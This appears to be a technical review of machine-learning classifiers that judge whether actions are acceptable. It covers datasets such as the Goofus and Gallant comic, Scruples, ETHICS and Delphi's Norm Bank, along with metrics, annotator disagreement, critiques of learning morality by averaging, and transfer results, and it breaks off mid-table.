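# Learning moral principles from annotated data: normative classifiers for agent behaviour

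## Verdicts, principles and classifiers: the basic ideas

A normative classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action and outputs how acceptable the action is by the norms of some group of people. It learns those norms from examples that people have labelled, not from rules a programmer writes. Researchers build such models mainly to guide or check an agent (a program that chooses its own actions), so that the agent does its task without behaving in ways people would object to.

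One line of this research takes its examples from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children how to behave by showing one boy, Gallant, acting well and another, Goofus, acting badly. One panel reads "Gallant does his studying before watching TV". A panel like this can carry two kinds of label. A verdict label only marks the action as acceptable or unacceptable. No annotator has to decide the verdict here, because everything Gallant does counts as acceptable and everything Goofus does as unacceptable. A principle label identifies the principle that the action upholds or violates. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin et al., 2025) suggests two for this panel, "be responsible" and "be compliant".

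Neither the verdict nor the principle label implies the other. If Goofus watched television and left his homework undone, the verdict would be reversed, but the relevant principle would still be "be responsible". A dataset of principle labels therefore also needs a compliance flag, which records whether the action followed the principle or broke it.

### Norms, values and principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules can work without being written down. They cover theft and broken promises but also how close to stand to someone in conversation, so the category is much wider than morality. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) quotes a stricter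 definition from Sumner, under which breaking a norm brings severe punishment such as social or religious exclusion. Few of the rules illustrated in a children's comic would count as norms under this definition.

The classifier papers use the wide sense of "normative". *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the *Goofus and Gallant* classifier, calls behaviour normative if it conforms to "expected societal norms and contracts" and non-normative if it deviates from them. As Peng and colleagues explain, non-normative behaviour fails to meet the standards that the relevant group shares, and those standards may concern only manners, so the term does not mean "immoral".

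A value is more general than a norm. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, for whom a value is a belief about desirable end states or ways of behaving. It holds across situations, guides how people choose and judge, and is ranked relative to the person's other values. Security and independence are values under this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Two people can hold the same values and still disagree about what to do because they rank them differently.

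"Principle" is the loosest of the three terms. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) defines a normative principle as a specific tenet that guides socially normative behaviour, such as "Be polite to others". It contrasts this with the norms in another dataset, Moral Stories, such as that you should return a jar of sugar once you have borrowed it. A classifier needs many examples of each thing it has to recognise, and "Be polite to others" fits hundreds of stories, while a rule as narrow as the one about sugar fits only one.

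The distinction between principles and values has since blurred. For their 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues took their principles, including "be responsible" and "be compliant", from the 54 values that Kiesel and colleagues had catalogued. Kiesel and colleagues phrase ways of behaving as "be ..." ("be honest") and end states as "have ..." ("have wealth"), and only the first kind reads naturally as a principle. In effect, a principle in this literature is any item on the principle list, the fixed set from which annotators or models choose.

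### Describing approval and saying what is right

The word "normative" is confusing here because philosophers use it differently. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a survey of 45 datasets, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two fields as is usually done: normative ethics studies what makes an act right or wrong, while descriptive ethics studies patterns in people's moral judgements without taking a position on whether those judgements are true. A normative classifier belongs to descriptive ethics. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) describe their approach in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* as descriptive ethics restricted to one given group of people. For the comic strip, that group is roughly the American adults who write for and buy a children's magazine.

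A description of people's norms can cover what they approve of (an injunctive norm) or what they actually do (a descriptive norm). *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks language models about both, using an observer who could report someone: "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" The answers can differ, since people may approve of reporting and still keep quiet. Verdict labels from the comic record approval. But to label sentences from an old handbook of story plots, Frazier and colleagues told crowd workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is closer to asking what people do. Scores on the comic and the handbook may therefore measure slightly different things.

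In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a model that answers moral questions about everyday situations, on 1.7 million judgements. They said they aimed strictly to describe common moral opinion. They had the model learn from examples partly because, they argued, people have not agreed on general moral principles and scientists should not impose their own. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to that paper, objects that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. It adds that someone describing moral opinion should expect to find conflicting judgements, but a system built to judge cannot simply leave the conflicts unresolved.

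The objection is hard to answer once an agent acts on a classifier's output. Even if the training data only record opinion, somebody has decided that this opinion should govern what the agent does. If the recorded norm is unfair, a more accurate classifier reproduces the unfairness more faithfully. As a modest remedy, Clausen and colleagues suggest speaking of a model's "agreement" with human labels instead of its "accuracy", so that nobody mistakes the labels for moral truth. Most papers still use "accuracy", which is best read as "match with the labels".

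### How a text classifier learns a verdict

Frazier and colleagues got their best results with BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text how words relate to their context. The classifier takes one sentence, which BERT converts into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the sentence. A final layer multiplies that vector by a set of weights to produce two raw scores, called logits, one for "acceptable" and one for "unacceptable". Each logit can be any number, positive or negative.

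Take a sentence that Al Nahian and colleagues use in their 2021 paper, "He finished his chores before playing", and suppose that the logits come out at 2.0 for acceptable and −0.5 for unacceptable (the numbers are invented). A function called softmax turns them into two positive shares that add up to 1:

p(acceptable) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^−0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.61) = 0.92

The last step is to apply a threshold, usually 0.5, at which the classifier outputs the label with the larger logit, here "acceptable". A cautious designer could require 0.95 before allowing an action, which would block this harmless sentence along with some harmful ones.

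Training sets the weights. For each labelled sentence, the training program computes a loss, −ln p(correct label). In the example, the loss is 0.08 if the label is "acceptable" and 2.58 if it is "unacceptable", so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a confident correct answer. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set several times. Researchers keep some labelled sentences out of training and score the classifier only on those, because a model can memorise its training sentences.

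Nobody gives the model a rule about chores. It learns whatever features of the wording go with each label, including features that have nothing to do with conduct. This is presumably why Frazier and colleagues replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a model could otherwise get every answer right from the name alone. The score of 0.92 does not measure how good the action is. The training labels have only two values, so a rude remark and a murder both count as "unacceptable", and the loss does not train the model to rank them.

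### Scoring the answers

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test sentences, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 are unacceptable. "Positive" here means unacceptable, because a safety check has to catch the unacceptable sentences.

| Correct label | Output "unacceptable" | Output "acceptable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 8 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Acceptable | 6 false positives (FP) | 74 true negatives (TN) | 80 |

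The five measures that the *Goofus and Gallant* papers report all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 82/100 = 0.82 |
| Precision: share of alarms that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Recall: share of unacceptable actions caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.47 |
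| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 520/1388 = 0.37 |

The classifier's accuracy of 82 per cent is only two points above the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer. Always answering "acceptable" would score 80 per cent on these sentences. The classifier also misses 12 of the 20 unacceptable actions. F1 can hide the same weakness. The classifier's F1 rises from 0.47 to 0.89 if "acceptable" is the positive class instead of "unacceptable", but always answering "acceptable" also gives 0.89. MCC, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.37 whichever class is positive, and a constant answer scores 0 by convention.

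This happens with real results too. On the sentences from the plot handbook, one of the simpler networks that Frazier and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 0.748 but an MCC of only 0.103. The precision and recall of their other models imply that about 74 per cent of those sentences have the same label, so the network had learned almost nothing beyond which label was more common.

With all five figures, readers can also check them against one another. Frazier and colleagues asked 20 people to label sentences from the comic, and reported an accuracy of 0.818, a precision of 0.925, a recall of 0.768 and an MCC of 0.277. A single table of counts with that accuracy, precision and recall would have an MCC of about 0.65. Either the paper averages the MCC in some other way, perhaps person by person, or the figure is a mistake.

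### Why anyone wants principle labels

All these measures assess verdicts, so a classifier could do well on every one without giving any reason for its answers. Al Nahian and colleagues added principles to the comic in 2022 partly because a wrong verdict is hard to explain or remedy if the system doesn't identify the principle at stake. A developer who can see that most of the errors involve honesty, for instance, knows what sort of examples to add.

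Recent evidence suggests that we can infer little from a verdict about the reasons behind it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short scenarios to human annotators and language models. Three leading commercial models of 2025 matched the annotators' majority verdict about 88 to 89 per cent of the time. When people and models judged an everyday action wrong, they also chose from ten principles to explain why. The overlap between a person's choices and a model's averaged 0.35, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). But the overlap between two human annotators was only 0.42, so much of the divergence also exists among people.

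Principle labels could also help where principles conflict. Jiang and colleagues mention lying to protect a loved one's feelings, which sets "it's wrong to lie" against "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones". A verdict label gives only the overall judgement. The comic also has an example, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry", where breaking the camera was wrong but admitting it was right. In 2025, Al Nahian and colleagues listed this among the cases that are hard for their verdict classifier.

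Their dataset cannot fully record that conflict. Each panel can have two principles but only one compliance flag, which depends on which boy is acting, so a panel cannot be marked as both upholding honesty and violating carefulness. The principle classifier also receives this flag as an input, so its explanations only name a principle that fits a verdict already given. That principle may be unrelated to how the verdict classifier reached its answer.

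Researchers first choose whose judgements to learn from, then train a classifier on those verdicts. To add principles, they list them, collect labels, measure how far the annotators agree, and train a second classifier to predict the principle. Finally, they use the classifiers' outputs to train an agent or to check its actions while it runs.

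## Choosing whose moral judgements to learn from

Every verdict label records somebody's judgement, so a classifier trained on these labels can only learn to agree with the people who made them. Researchers have taken verdicts from the makers of a children's comic, strangers on an internet forum, paid workers who write short scenarios, and a pool of earlier datasets. The choice of source also determines which situations the training data covers and whether it includes cases that people disagree about.

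### Where the verdicts come from

Frazier and colleagues took the text of each *Goofus and Gallant* panel, labelled it by which boy acts, and replaced the names with pronouns. The strip dates from the 1940s and the conventions it teaches have changed since, so they used only strips from 1995 to 2017, which gave them 1,387 sentences. The judges are in effect the people who write and edit *Highlights*, the magazine that prints the strip, and they judge how a boy behaves in situations young children meet.

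Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, wanted situations that adults had really been in, so they used "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers answer with initials that stand for one of five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. A program collected these verdicts from comments posted between November 2018 and April 2019. It ignored replies to other comments, to keep the votes more independent, and recovered the original wording of each story, since posters can edit their stories after reading the reaction. The resulting dataset has 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgements. The team checked a sample by hand and found an average F1 of 0.92 for the extracted verdicts, so the program misread some of them.

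The other part of Scruples reduces the stories to short phrases and pairs them at random. In one pair, the actions are telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five paid workers who compared them chose the library remark as less ethical. From 10,000 such pairs, a model can learn to rank actions by how bad people find them, which it cannot learn from plain verdict labels.

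Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, paid workers to write the situations as well as judge them. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four cover justice, duties, virtues and well-being, and the fifth, "commonsense morality", comes closest to verdict labels. For this part, each worker wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The two had to be worded similarly so that a model could not get the answer from the topic alone. The comic partly shares this advantage because it shows both boys in the same situation. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 10,000 short scenarios this way and added 11,000 longer ones from the forum that Scruples also uses.

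Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a pool of existing datasets. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives the size of each part. About 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgements, or nearly nine-tenths, come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of crowd workers' rules of thumb. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, 28,000 from a dataset about offensive social media posts, and 21,000 from ETHICS.

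The team used templates to turn all of this into questions and answers, and trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the result. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. On judgements kept out of training, it matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, against 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a general model from 2023. The commercial models of 2025 that Machidon and colleagues tested came much closer to Delphi's figure, though on different scenarios.

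Not all of the pooled judgements are moral. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", and outputs "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, though the reason is religious in one case and medical in the other. Jiang and colleagues say that they included social conventions on purpose, because recent moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. This is a fair defence of including conventions such as table manners, but it doesn't justify including medical advice about allergies.

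### What happens when the judges disagree

Each team had its own rule for items that divided the judges.

| Labels | Judgements per item | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | None: the label depends on which boy acts | Every sentence |
| Plot handbook (Frazier and colleagues) | 5 workers | Items with at most one dissenter: 555 of 900 |
| Science fiction summaries (Frazier and colleagues) | 5 workers | Items with no dissenter: 445 of 800 |
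| Scruples, anecdotes | 8 forum votes (median) | Every anecdote, with its vote counts |
| Scruples, pairs of actions | At least 5 workers | Every pair, with its vote counts |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 5 workers | Items on which at least 4 agreed |
| ETHICS, long scenarios | At least 100 forum votes | Items with at least 95% on one side |

Frazier and colleagues tested their comic-trained classifier on the handbook and the science fiction summaries. Their rules removed 38 per cent of the handbook data and 44 per cent of the summary data. This gives some idea of how often five people fail to agree about an action in a story, a problem the comic avoids only because nobody votes on it.

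Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out hard cases. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and they treat "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason. They also set aside about 1,000 forum stories on which the vote was close to even, and tested whether a model trained on the clear cases would be less certain about these. They scored this with AUROC, which is the chance that the model is less certain about a randomly chosen contested story than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Three language models of the time scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a classifier trained only on clear cases may give a confident verdict on a question that splits the public.

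Lourie and colleagues did the opposite and had their models predict how the votes would divide. An ordinary classifier is badly suited to this because its softmax output gives only one probability per verdict. An output of 0.5 for "the author is wrong" could mean that readers are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to be nearly unanimous, with either verdict equally probable.

Their alternative keeps the exponential that softmax computes from each logit, α_j = e^(z_j), but treats it as a parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible division of the votes. The expected share for verdict j is α_j / Σ_k α_k, the same number that softmax gives, but the size of the α values adds information. In an invented example with two verdicts, α = (0.1, 0.1) and α = (50, 50) both give each verdict an expected share of 0.5. The first predicts a lopsided vote,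 with either verdict equally likely to win, while the second predicts an even split. An agent could reasonably ask a person for guidance in both cases, but only the second indicates that people themselves disagree.

The gain in practice was small. On the anecdotes, the better of the two language models that Lourie and colleagues tried improved its cross-entropy (a loss for which lower is better) from 1.046 to 1.030. They estimated that a perfect predictor, which would give the true division of opinion on every story, would score 0.742. They also estimated that even this predictor would reach an F1 of only 0.707 when predicting the winning verdict, since a handful of votes on a divisive story could easily have gone the other way. On the short pairs of actions the figure was 0.846. A low score on such data therefore partly reflects disagreement among the voters.

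The Norm Bank inherits each source dataset's way of handling disagreement between annotators. Delphi gives a single answer to each question, so users cannot see whether the annotators behind it disagreed.

### Whose norms these are

All four sources are mainly American, but they draw on different groups of people. The comic contains what adults at one American magazine think young children should learn, and Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that it models only Western, and specifically American, values. The forum's judges are much younger than the average parent or editor. Clausen and colleagues describe Reddit's users as primarily young men in North America, and crowd workers as often liberal, young and North American. The workers for ETHICS came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's contributors as mostly educated, white and American.

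To see how much the annotators' country matters, Hendrycks and colleagues asked ten English-speaking workers in India to relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The majority verdict matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The result is weaker evidence of shared morality than it looks, because they had already removed scenarios on which the first group of workers disagreed. They had also told workers to avoid certain topics, which probably include those on which countries differ most.

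Using several datasets does not necessarily widen the range of judges. Clausen and colleagues found that 27 of the 45 datasets in their survey derive from one another, and that most of these go back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social Chemistry 101, which all rely heavily on Reddit and crowd workers. A model that does well on five benchmarks may therefore have matched the judgements of much the same people each time. The comic is not derived from these datasets, so even if its labels are no better than theirs, they offer a check that does not depend on Reddit.

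### Does a corpus written to teach have a cleaner signal?

Al Nahian and colleagues make a stronger claim for the comic. They argue that text scraped from the web carries the biases of online communities, and that people without expertise write the crowdsourced stories. Each strip is written to teach one particular lesson, which they think strengthens the signal enough to offset the small size of the corpus. They criticise Delphi's training data on the same grounds.

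A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on sentences from the comic and another on the same number of sentences from the forum, then score both on a third collection. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect and mixed.

The comic's labels do not appear to be unusually clean. The 20 people who labelled its sentences for Frazier and colleagues matched the comic only 81.8 per cent of the time, well below the 93.9 per cent for ETHICS in India. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Indian one uses the majority of ten people for each item, which smooths out individual slips. The 20 people also followed the plot handbook's instructions, which asked about surprise. Gallant is better behaved than most boys, so some of their "errors" may have been sensible answers to that question. But part of the mismatch probably comes from the rule that labels each sentence according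 to which boy it describes. Without the boy's name and the accompanying panel, a sentence may not show what he did right or wrong.

The evidence on dataset size is more favourable to the comic. Hendrycks and colleagues thought their 130,000 examples were enough to test a model's grasp of ethics but not to teach it. Jiang and colleagues later found that Delphi could reach 86.9 per cent agreement after training on 0.1 per cent of its examples, which is at most about 1,700 judgements and close to the number of sentences in the comic. Training on the rest of the data added only about six points. A large language model evidently learns most of what it needs from ordinary text, and a small set of labels can be enough to bring it out.

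However, those 1,700 judgements came from the same varied pool as the test questions, while the comic's sentences are all about childhood. Another of Delphi's experiments suggests that variety matters more than volume. The team trained one version only on bare actions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture was a seventh of the size but gave better agreement, 89.7 against 87.1 per cent. This supports Al Nahian and colleagues' belief that a well-chosen small corpus can beat a larger one. But the improvement here came from context, and there is no sign that using text written to teach has the same effect.

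The comic's main weakness is that it covers a narrow range of situations. Lourie and colleagues avoided fiction because writers choose what is worth telling, which gives a distorted picture of the situations people face. Their forum is full of quarrels with partners, parents, flatmates and employers, most of which would be out of place in a magazine for young children. The forum is also skewed, because people post when they are in doubt and tell only their side. Voters blame the other person in 54.4 per cent of votes and the poster in 29.8 per cent. But the forum includes cases where decent people disagree. In the comic, one boy is always right and the other always wrong, so it provides no examples labelled as borderline for training a classifier.

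The comic might be the better source for an agent that does household chores around children. An agent that negotiates contracts or handles medical records would face many situations that neither source covers well.

### What an average of judgements can justify

Talat and colleagues criticise Delphi, but they intend their objection to cover any model that learns to give moral verdicts from labelled text, whoever labelled it. Even a perfect model of this kind would only reproduce the spread of answers its annotators would have given when they labelled the data, and the most common answer could still be wrong. People work out their ethics through debate, often by dissenting from what their society accepts, but averaging fixes the majority view of one moment and discards the dissent. A model trained on the average opinion of a society that accepted some cruel practice would mark the practice's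 first critics as wrong.

Frazier and colleagues left out strips from before 1995 because conventions had changed, and they removed overtly racist or misogynistic events from the 1928 plot handbook. Both decisions seem right, but they relied on a moral view that the researchers already held and that labelled data from the period could not have supplied.

Talat and colleagues also worry about responsibility. People can be asked to defend their moral judgements and held accountable for them, but a model cannot, so automating the judgement prevents the debate that should follow. They therefore call such models unsafe "at any accuracy". Recruiting more annotators, or a more diverse group of them, would not answer this objection.

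Jiang and colleagues reply that their aim is descriptive, and that they released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements "without necessarily endorsing" them. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. They concede that a crowd's shared prejudices will end up in the model, and point out that Rawls later corrected his method by adding that principles of justice should also constrain the judgements, with each adjusted in light of the other. They say Delphi carries out only the half of this method that starts from judgements, though they report two experiments that combine it with principles imposed from above.

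This reply is a substantial concession, because if principles have to correct the crowd, the crowd's verdict was never authoritative. Somebody then has to choose and defend the principles, which brings back the researchers' own values that learning from examples was supposed to minimise. The team also now describes Delphi more modestly. In the abstract of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, it wrote of "teaching machines moral sense", while in the 2025 abstract it says that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of US participants.

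A developer could aim more narrowly for what might be called normative alignment with a stated group. The developer names a group and a period and claims only that the agent behaves as that group's norms require, not that the norms are correct. Frazier and colleagues come close to this when they say that their method could align an agent with another culture, given a comparable set of stories from it. The objection about averaging is then much weaker, since Talat and colleagues accept that a model might be useful for measuring what a population thinks.

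But they add that anyone who uses a model this way should compare it with established methods such as surveys. Clausen and colleagues likewise hold that even a perfectly representative sample would not yield correct moral answers, but that the labels should still represent the people concerned. The comic does poorly by this standard, because a few editors chose what counts as good behaviour and nobody sampled American parents. The best classifier in the 2019 study agreed with the comic more often than the 20 human labellers did, so it had learned the magazine's view of conduct, which may differ from its readers' view.

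Naming the group also does not explain why its norms should govern an agent that deals with people outside it. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and ask anyone deploying such a model to consider its users' norms first. Considering only users may still be too narrow, because an agent's actions also affect people who never chose to use it.

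## Training a classifier that says only acceptable or unacceptable

Researchers need surprisingly few labelled examples to train such a classifier. Frazier and colleagues trained their models on half of the comic's 1,387 sentences and tested them on the rest. BERT's accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent to 90.8 per cent after fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing language model's weights for a new task. The people who labelled the sentences reached only 81.8 per cent, but they had not gone through hundreds of labelled panels first, so BERT's lead probably reflects its practice with the comic's conventions.

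*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 832 training sentences and 555 test sentences. BERT scored 94.1 per cent and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, 93.7 per cent. Acceptable and unacceptable sentences were almost equally common in the test set, so always giving the more common answer would have scored about 50 per cent. BERT's precision and recall imply 33 mistakes, 15 in one direction and 18 in the other, so it did not favour either answer. BERT dates from 2018, and the team did not report how a current general-purpose model performs on the same sentences.

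### Conduct or tone

The scores might be so high simply because Gallant's sentences sound pleasant and Goofus's sound unpleasant. Al Nahian and colleagues checked this with a ready-made sentiment model, trained on film reviews to tell positive text from negative. It scored 62.5 per cent on the comic, with an MCC of 0.26, so tone gives some clue to the verdict, but not nearly enough to explain 94 per cent. The comparison slightly favours BERT, which had trained on 832 sentences from the comic, while the sentiment model had never seen it. A model that had learned which pleasant and unpleasant words this comic uses might score higher from tone alone.

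Peng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in other text. They labelled 300 sentences from science fiction plot summaries and 300 written by a language model, using both a normative classifier and a dictionary that scores words as positive or negative. The two labels conflicted for 46.9 per cent of the sentences. One sentence they list as non-normative, "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy", has hardly any negative words. Since both labels came from software, some of the conflicts must be errors by one program or the other.

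### Adding the pictures

Most panels from 2001 onwards also have a usable picture, which gave Al Nahian and colleagues a smaller set of 819 panels with both text and image. They trained models on the text, on the picture, and on both. For pictures they used a Vision Transformer (ViT), which turns an image into a vector much as BERT does with a sentence. The combined model, a "dual encoder", runs ViT and BERT side by side, maps their vectors into a shared space, and uses both to classify the panel.

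The team lists 164 test panels, but its scores fit a test set of 155, of which 91 have the same label. The number of correct answers below is based on the 155-panel set.

| Input | Model | Correct (of 155) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority baseline | 91 | 58.7% |
| Picture | ViT with new layers added | 109 | 70.3% |
| Picture | ViT, standard classifier | 112 | 72.3% |
| Text | BERT with new layers added | 110 | 71.0% |
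| Text | BERT, standard classifier | 113 | 72.9% |
| Both | Dual encoder | 119 | 76.8% |

Al Nahian and colleagues write that combining text and pictures "significantly improves" the result. The dual encoder beat the best text model by six panels. By the usual test for two models that answer the same questions, that lead is statistically significant only if the dual encoder corrected six of the text model's mistakes and made no new ones. It beat the two models it was built from by larger margins, nine and ten panels. Pictures probably help, but the test set is too small to show how much.

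It is also unclear what the image models learned. The researchers replaced the boys' names with pronouns in the text, but they describe no similar step for the drawings, which show the same two boys every month. An image model could therefore gain some of its accuracy by recognising Goofus. Covering the faces or testing the model on drawings of other children would show whether it does.

### Why text scores 94 per cent in one test and 73 in another

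The same kind of BERT classifier, given text from the same comic, scored 94.1 per cent on the full set and 72.9 per cent on the illustrated one. Al Nahian and colleagues do not explain the 21-point difference, which is much too large to be due to chance with 155 panels.

A shortage of training data cannot be the main reason, because the illustrated set had 655 training panels and Frazier and colleagues had reached 90.8 per cent with about 690 sentences.

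The illustrated panels do not seem especially hard to judge from their text, even though the picture tells part of the story. They make up 59 per cent of the full set, so about 328 of the 555 sentences in the larger test should have come from them. Even if all 33 of BERT's mistakes were among those 328, it would still have judged 90 per cent of them correctly. This assumes that the larger test did not happen to leave out most of the illustrated panels.

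The remaining explanation is some difference in how the team prepared the text, trained the models or divided the data. The division matters because the two panels of a strip describe the same situation. If Gallant's panel is in the training set and Goofus's is in the test set, the model has already trained on the topic and probably on much of the wording. This may not help, because the two panels have opposite labels and a model that had only memorised the topic would get the second one wrong. But a comic that teaches manners for 23 years is bound to repeat its lessons, and training on an earlier panel with nearly the same sentence and the same label would help a great deal.

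Several inexpensive tests could settle the matter:

- Keep both panels of a strip on the same side of the split, and repeat the experiment with several random splits.
- Train on the earlier years and test on the later ones, with near-duplicates removed.
- Train on the text of the 819 illustrated panels using exactly the settings that gave 94 per cent.
- Give each classifier the other's test sentences, leaving out any that it saw in training.
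- Count a strip as correct only if the classifier judges both panels correctly.

The last of these would also show whether a classifier relies on the topic. If its mistakes on the two panels were unrelated, a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy would get both panels right in about 88 per cent of strips (0.94 × 0.94). A classifier that relied only on the topic would give both boys the same verdict, so it would get both panels right in none of them.

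*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024), a project for a course on AI alignment, gives some reason to expect a drop. Fitzgerald used contrast sets to test classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a crowd-written collection also used to train Delphi. Contrast sets are test items edited slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes while most of the wording stays the same. The edits substantially reduced the classifiers' performance. Clausen and colleagues also recommend assessing how consistent and certain a model's moral judgements are, which a single accuracy figure on a fixed test set does not measure.

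### Transfer to plots and science fiction

A classifier that works only on the comic would be of little use to an agent, so Frazier and colleagues also tried theirs on the plot handbook *Plotto* and on the science fiction summaries. They tested it both without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer, and after some extra training on the new text.

On *Plotto*, a classifier trained only on the comic had an accuracy of 0.741, a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 0.535. An accuracy of 74 per cent sounds respectable until one works out the majority baseline, which follows from these three numbers. Let π be the share of test items in the positive class, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. As a share of all items, the classifier misses π(1 − R) and raises false alarms on πR(1/P − 1). These are all of its errors, so they must add up to 1 − A. Solving for π gives

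π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P) = 0.259 / (1 − 1.070 + 1.083) = 0.256

One class makes up 25.6 per cent of the items, so a baseline that always guesses the other class would be right 74.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the classifier. The printed figures are consistent with a test set of 278 sentences, of which the classifier got 206 right, one fewer than the baseline.

The classifier had still learned something. These are the counts that fit:

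| Correct label | Classifier: less common label | Classifier: more common label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common | 38 | 33 | 71 |
| More common | 39 | 168 | 207 |

The classifier recognised 54 per cent of the less common class and 81 per cent of the more common one. Its MCC works out at 0.34, against 0 for a constant answer. The more common label is probably "unacceptable", since crowd workers rejected 73 per cent of the sentences that Peng and colleagues' language model wrote after training on *Plotto*. If so, a program that forbade everything could match the classifier's accuracy but would be useless for guiding an agent.

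Part of the trouble is that the comic contains equal numbers of good and bad actions, while *Plotto* has about three bad ones for every good one. A classifier trained on the comic doesn't account for this difference. If its probabilities are otherwise sound, a developer can correct for this by adding the logarithm of the new odds, here ln(207/71) ≈ 1.07, to the logit of the more common class. But the developer needs to know roughly how common each class is in the new text, and can find that out only by labelling some of it.

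The science fiction result is better. The same calculation gives a majority baseline of about 63 per cent, or 140 correct out of 223, and the best model scored 73.1 per cent, or 163 correct. This is surprising at first because Peng and colleagues describe the science fiction summaries, which are full of aliens and spaceships, as the more distant of the two kinds of text. One likely reason is that the science fiction test included only sentences with a unanimous verdict, so it had fewer doubtful cases.

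In their 2021 paper on training agents, Al Nahian and colleagues overstate how well the 2019 classifiers transferred. They cite the results as 83 and 85 per cent "on zero-shot transfer tasks", but in the original tables only classifiers trained further on labelled sentences from the new collection scored that high. The mistake matters because the agents in the 2021 paper relied on a classifier trained only on the comic.

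Peng and colleagues' results depended heavily on the extra training. With it, classifiers that had started from the comic reached 89.7 per cent on *Plotto* and 87.5 per cent on science fiction, but only 81.3 and 82.1 per cent when a language model had generated the sentences. The comic classifier "did not transfer well" to ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events, so the team collected new labels and trained another classifier from scratch, which reached 94.6 per cent. They conclude that the classifier has good zero-shot transfer to more datasets, but every classifier in their table had trained on labels from the dataset it was tested on.

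The comic therefore seems a good starting point for training on a new kind of text, but the evidence that it can replace that training is weak.

### Actions that fit neither label

The classifier fails on ROCstories, even though stories about jogging and school tests should be closer to a children's comic than stories about spaceships are. Peng and colleagues note that such everyday events usually have no strong connection with norms. The comic has no neutral panels, so a classifier trained on it gets no examples of sentences that deserve neither label, but it must still assign one.

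The 2021 paper shows what can happen. Al Nahian and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe 36 actions from three text-based games in their own words. They then ran the comic classifier on three descriptions of each action and averaged its confidence in each label. (The two averages need not add up to 1.)

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
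| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
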